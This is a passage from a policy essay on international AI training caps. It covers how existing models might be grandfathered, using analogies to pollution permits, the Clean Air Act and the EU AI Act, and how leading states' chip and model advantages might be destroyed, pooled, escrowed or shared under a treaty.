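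Letting leaders keep their advantage also has to be necessary to win their agreement, and nobody has tested what terms they would accept. Amodei's promise that a slowdown need not end America's lead suggests that keeping the lead is one of the conditions. President Trump rejected a slowdown that would have left every existing model in use, so exempting existing models may not be enough to win Washington's agreement.

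States that are behind can also demand concessions if an agreement would not work without them. Before the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, rich countries drafted a text that, by developing countries' calculations, would still have let rich countries emit about twice as much per person as developing ones in 2050. Someone leaked the text, which caused an outcry. In the accord that followed, most countries in both groups agreed to set targets, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had limited only the richer ones. The rich countries also promised funding that would rise towards $100 billion a year by 2020. China could bargain like this over AI, but countries whose signatures the leaders do not need would find it harder.

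### What sparing old power plants did

Economists have studied two kinds of grandfathering with very different effects. One is giving away pollution permits. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. Caney and Hepburn (2011), in *Carbon Trading*, describe such schemes as an important part of climate policy in the European Union, Japan and New Zealand. The European scheme required governments to give away at least 95 percent of permits in 2005–2007 and at least 90 percent in 2008–2012.

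A company that gets free permits still has a reason to pollute less. If permits sell for €20 a tonne and it can cut 100 tonnes for €15 a tonne, it can sell the spare permits and gain €500. The free permits make the company richer, but total emissions stay within the cap. European electricity companies added the market price of permits to their customers' bills, although they had received most of the permits for free.

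The other kind exempts old equipment from a standard that new equipment must meet, and gives owners no such reason to change. Under the American Clean Air Act, the mildest limits apply to plants that predate 1971 and have not been significantly modified. According to Potts, federal rules do not cover most of these plants' emissions.

Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, could add more than $100 million to the cost of a new coal plant. If a new plant would save its owner $8 million a year in fuel and repairs, but its scrubbers would cost $12 million a year, the owner would keep the old plant running. Some plants that had seemed close to the end of their useful lives in 1970 were still operating 45 years later.

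The economist Robert Stavins, whose 2005 paper Potts cites, called such rules vintage-differentiated regulation. Stavins argued that they slow the replacement of old equipment, raise the cost of reducing pollution, and can leave more pollution than having no rule would. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 American electric utilities between 1969 and 1983. They estimated that regulation had made the utilities' equipment about three years older on average, an increase of roughly a quarter. The effect on sulphur emissions was less clear.

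A training cap would be this second kind of grandfathering, because A could not sell its exemption and would gain nothing by retiring its model. Companies now replace their best models within a year or so. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, A would have little reason to replace its 5 × 10^26 FLOP model until new ones caught up. That would take nearly six years if training methods improved threefold a year, so some of today's models could still be in use in 2032.

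The cap is partly meant to cause that delay, for the sake of safety. New power plants were cleaner than old ones, so keeping the old ones did harm, whereas a larger new model may be more dangerous than the one it replaces. The economists' warning applies more directly to small models. Under the MIRI draft, a new model trained with 10^23 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while a far larger old one could stay in use without retroactive approval of its training. A company might then keep using the old model for work that a smaller, safer one could do.

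Owners also spend money to protect and stretch an exemption. The Clean Air Act's stricter standards apply to an old plant if its owner makes a physical change that increases emissions, but not if the work is routine maintenance. Owners therefore have an incentive to describe large projects as routine maintenance. The equivalent dispute over AI would be about how much further training turns an old model into a new one. The MIRI draft's numerical limit on post-training is easier to apply than the word "routine".

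### Older AI under the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets out how the law treats AI that was already on the market. The Act does not cap training, but it requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Stricter rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

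| What was already on the market | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems that private companies use | Only if their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Systems for banned uses | No exemption for age |

The two-year delay for general-purpose models helped companies that already had such models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff, so the delay did not cover it. The rules for private high-risk systems are much closer to the Clean Air Act, because an old system can escape them indefinitely if its owner does not change the design.

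The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's proposal for these changes moved the cutoff for older systems along with the start date. Under that proposal, a hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 would be exempt as long as its design stayed much the same, while a rival's tool launched in January 2028 would have to comply in full. The proposal did not change the August 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models.

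That deadline is the fairer precedent for a training cap, since every developer ends up under the same rules. But a company can bring an old model into line with the AI Act by testing and documenting it, whereas it cannot make a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP comply with a cap of 10^24. A similar deadline in a training cap would therefore require the company to switch the model off.

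## How existing AI advantages could be reduced or shared

A deadline for switching off old models would end one of the leading countries' advantages. Governments could also reduce the number of chips those countries hold, or leave models and chips in place and let other countries use them. Much depends on what inspectors can check, and they can count chips far more easily than copies of a model.

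### Destroying, switching off or limiting chips

Destroying chips is the easiest of these cuts to verify. MIRI describes inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras, all with current technology. They could also watch a machine crush the chips, much as American and Soviet inspectors watched crews destroy missiles under the INF Treaty.

Inspectors could confirm the loss only of chips that the owner had declared. Barnett expects trouble with smuggled chips, which leave no formal records, and with military data centres that governments may refuse to open to them. Timing signals between a chip and several servers can show roughly where the chip is, but the owner of a hidden chip would not connect it.

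Switching chips off is easier to reverse. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips have no power. Owners would lose the income from running models but could reconnect the chips if they changed their minds.

A limit on inference would let owners keep some of that income but would be harder to police. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. Power meters and cloud providers' billing records already work. Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to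 four years to develop these meters, and another four years to install them in enough data centres. On that timeline, a government that signed in 2027 could not rely on them before 2032.

Destroying chips also lengthens breakout time, the time a state would need to build what an agreement forbids after deciding to break it. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding the chips and their supply chain might take a decade or more, but they accepted a shorter breakout time to win political support and keep existing models in use.

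They are optimistic that strong inspection, backed by governments willing to enforce the rules, would stop a rogue state in time. That optimism is reasonable if governments act within weeks of a warning, but not if they argue for months.

The estimate of a decade assumes that chip factories also close. If they kept running and the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would make enough new chips to replace half of today's stock in about five months.

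### Three ways to divide 100 units

Suppose state A has 70 units of installed compute, and states B and C have 15 each. This is close to estimates of the real distribution. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has about five times as much computing power as China, and that China has about 15 percent of the world's total.

Suppose the 100 units equal 20 million H100 chips, roughly the world's stock at the end of 2025, and each state can put a tenth of its chips into one training run. The last two columns show how long A and B would need for a forbidden run of 10^28 FLOP, a size chosen only for illustration.

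| | A | B | C | Units destroyed | A's lead over B | A's run | B's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.7 times | 83 days | 386 days |
| Everyone halves | 35 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 50 | 4.7 times | 165 days | 772 days |
| Equal ceiling of 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 55 | None | 386 days | 386 days |
| Shared pool of 30 from A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1.3 times | 145 days | 193 days |

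In the last row, B and C each use half of the pool in addition to their own chips.

Halving everyone's chips would leave A with the same proportional lead, much as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty fixed the ratio between fleets. It would also hurt B and C more than A if they had barely enough chips for their hospitals and universities.

The equal ceiling destroys only five more units than halving does, and it removes A's lead completely. It is also better for safety, because it raises the shortest time in which any state could finish the forbidden run from 83 days to 386, while halving raises it only to 165. But A would have to give up 79 percent of its chips while B and C gave up none, so its government would probably ask for something large in return.

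The pool cuts A's lead to 1.3 times without destroying anything. If A could use a third of the pool too, the split would be 50, 25 and 25, and A's lead would be 2 times. The pool also halves B's breakout time, assuming B could misuse its share without anyone stopping it.

The pool's location matters as much as its size. If the chips stayed in A's data centres, A could take them back and have 70 units the same day. If they moved to B, B could seize them and have 45 units to A's 40. The pool would be better placed in a neutral country, run by operators who answered to all three states.

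### Pools and joint projects

Researchers have proposed shared computing projects for years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project, set up by treaty, that would give sidelined states some influence over AI development and a share of the benefits. Scholefield and colleagues include a joint laboratory in their list of incentives that might persuade states to sign a safety treaty.

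*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) compares a shared pool with subsidies for cloud computing. Subsidies are more flexible, because whoever pays can raise, lower or withdraw them as needs change. That flexibility is also a drawback for a trailing state. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use the offer of AI benefits to push weaker countries into policies that go against the weaker countries' interests.

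Public computing schemes already exist, including America's National AI Research Resource, Britain's AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputers. Dennis and colleagues note that such schemes are mostly in rich countries and may widen the gap with poor ones. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, open rules on who qualifies, and independent review of applications. Development banks and donors would help pay for access. These measures would give trailing states more computing power without requiring leading states to hand over chips they already have.

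Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a pool would do little for new training, since even a small cluster can reach that limit quickly. Its main use would be running models, so B and C would also need access to a model worth running.

### Withdrawing, sharing or releasing models

If a government ordered A to delete its largest model, other governments could not check that A had obeyed. Training a frontier model creates many copies on different machines, and developers save more as they go. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Customers would notice that the service had closed, and inspectors could check that large data centres were no longer running the model, but A's army could still keep a hidden copy on a few chips. Withdrawing the model would therefore end A's commercial advantage but might leave it a secret military one.

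Escrow would address a different worry, that A could cut other countries off from its model. A would deposit a copy of the weights with a neutral body, which could run the model for those countries if that happened. This would have protected foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, when the US government ordered the company to exclude them. A would still have the model, and the neutral body would become a target for thieves.

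Post-training limits like those in the MIRI draft stop an owner from improving an old model, but they don't help a state that has no such model.

Selling access over the internet is the easiest way to share a model, and companies already do it. The owner can block dangerous requests and suspend customers, which keeps the risk fairly low, but it can also suspend a whole country. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a middle way, in which a joint project could license national bodies to offer its model in their own countries or adapt it to local uses. Belfield also considers transferring a model to licensed bodies. The US government would find it harder to switch off a copy on Brazilian servers than a service in Virginia, but every extra copy would need guarding.

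Releasing a model's weights removes the owner's control completely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that users keep more of the money they make with a released model, because they no longer pay its developer. It also predicts that a shortage of chips and money will keep outsiders from competing at the frontier. In the example above, A could still run 4.7 times as many copies of a released model as B could. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

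### People, data and money

Leaders' advantages in skill are harder to reduce, because governments cannot confiscate what engineers know. Dennis and colleagues suggest university partnerships, research grants and training centres, and compare them with the technical help that the IAEA gives its members on nuclear energy. Training alone may not be enough. They report that in 2022 only about one-fifth of AI researchers trained in India had stayed there, so a joint institute would also need to offer good jobs.

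MAGIC would recruit from many countries but screen applicants for security as well as expertise. The screening might keep a trailing state's researchers away from the most valuable work. An institute that published its methods would spread skills more widely, including to people who had failed the screening.

Dennis and colleagues also suggest larger open datasets and data trusts, which hold data for the public's benefit. These would help developers working in languages that the leading models handle badly. But companies could not add their private records of how people use AI without exposing their customers.

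Money is easier to share than any of the stocks. Governments could give poor countries cash, shares in AI companies or payments from a global fund. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Such transfers would make a country richer but no closer to having its own model, so they would compensate for a leader's advantage without reducing it.

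### Why safety and sharing conflict

The measures that would help a trailing state most also worry security officials most. If the leading state, A, released its best model, the trailing state, B, would have it within hours, but so would criminals who want to hack hospitals. If A instead destroyed most of its chips, the gap would narrow without giving anyone a dangerous ability. But that would not help B's clinics, and it would harm A's.

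The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan aims to reduce existing AI advantages without destroying chips. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the two countries would stop improving AI software but keep building chips, and companies would have to publish their algorithms. By 2040 the United States would hold 35 percent of the computing power covered by the deal, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent.

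To enforce the deal, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres.

Forethought, a research group, argues that the extra chips built under Plan A would fuel any intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that people lose track. Under the plan, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that might have taken a year would take about two weeks. In 2040 it could take less than a day. More countries would also be able to start an intelligence explosion.

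These speeds are guesses that rest on other guesses, but the direction of the effect is plausible. A contributor to the plan partly agrees in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, writing that a badly run pause could leave more chips in the world and so lead to a faster, more dangerous race, but still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

Forethought also dislikes the levelling itself, because if the deal failed, China would have nearly caught up in both chips and algorithms. Forethought fears that a Chinese victory could lead to a global dictatorship. A Chinese reader could make the same argument against keeping America ahead.

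The plan also shows how a hidden reserve of chips can undo a fair division. Countries would store some chips out of their rivals' reach in the proportions they held before the deal, with 80 percent belonging to America, 8 percent to China and 12 percent to everyone else. If America and China destroyed each other's data centres, America's lead over China would grow from about 2 times to 10 times. A drawdown that missed stored chips could therefore leave a trailing state worse off than no drawdown.

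*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no procedure other than threats and bargaining for deciding what governments may do with the chips. It also objects that monitors could read most of what people ask AI systems, because the plan would strictly limit the computing power available for private use. The AI Futures Project replied that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present, and that the plan could work with much more private use. A shared pool would also raise the questions of who decides how it is used and who can monitor that use.

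Of all these options, an equal ceiling on chips combined with guaranteed access to models does the least damage to either aim. It lengthens breakout time, narrows the gap and keeps the weights where they can be guarded. It also requires the most from the leading state. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to leave export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of their talks. That may be sensible for a first meeting, but it excludes nearly everything a trailing state would want to discuss.

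### When the cap is raised

Most proposed caps are meant to be temporary, and unequal stocks of chips would matter again when they ended. If governments decided that AI had become safe enough and raised the limit to 10^28 FLOP, with chips still split 70, 15 and 15, A would finish a model at the new limit in 83 days and B in 386. A would have the only such model for about ten months, even if B had caught up with A's old model under the cap.

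Finke expects governments to raise the limit in steps. Small steps would shrink the gap at first, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would take A 8 days and B 39. If governments waited for the slowest member to finish before each increase, A's lead at that step would be a month. The gap would still reach ten months at 10^28 FLOP.

A known end date for a cap would increase A's advantage. Finke warns that developers who expected the cap to expire would prepare beforehand, and A could order more chips and collect more data than anyone else.

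A fixed drawdown schedule could remove A's chip advantage before the limit was raised. A would give up 11 units a year for five years, and the treaty would forbid raising the limit until inspectors had confirmed the last cut. All three states would then need 386 days. If the agreement also controlled chip production, A might not have to destroy any chips. If a fifth of A's chips wore out each year without being replaced, while B and C kept their 15 units, A would be down to 15 in about seven years.

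A could still quit halfway through the cuts. After three years of the faster schedule, it would have 37 units, more than twice as many as B. Because the limit could not rise until the leader finished its cuts, a leader that wanted to build larger models would have a reason to finish, though one content with its old model would have much less.

A review date would give trailing states a chance to reopen the terms. Finke suggests a first period of five years. If the members could not then agree on conditions for relaxing the limit, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

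If training methods improved threefold a year, five years would be slightly too short for B to match A's old model under a cap of 10^24 operations. When the agreement ended, A would still have the better model and the chips to build the next one first. A two-year extension would let B catch up with the old model but would not reduce A's chip stock. The review would help B more if the treaty specified in advance that a deadlock would trigger a cut in the largest chip stock.

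Finke also warns that someone might work to keep an agreement in place after AI had become safe. The owner of a model that nobody else is allowed to build would have an obvious motive to do so.

The treaty could instead set different start dates. B and C could start training at the new limit at once, while A waited 303 days so that everyone finished together. Inspectors could check this easily because they would already be watching for large runs. But the developers with the least experience of large runs would then be the first to train models of a new and possibly dangerous size. A speed limit of 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second on any single run would avoid that, since A would also need 386 days. A could use its spare chips to run more copies of the finished model.

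Members could also train the first model together, in a globally monitored project like the one Scher and colleagues mention. Finke assumes that everyone outside such a project would still be under the limit. This arrangement would remove A's head start if A joined. The state with the most chips would be the hardest to leave out, and Finke points out that if the treaty required a particular state to take part before the limits could end, that state would have considerable power to keep them in force.
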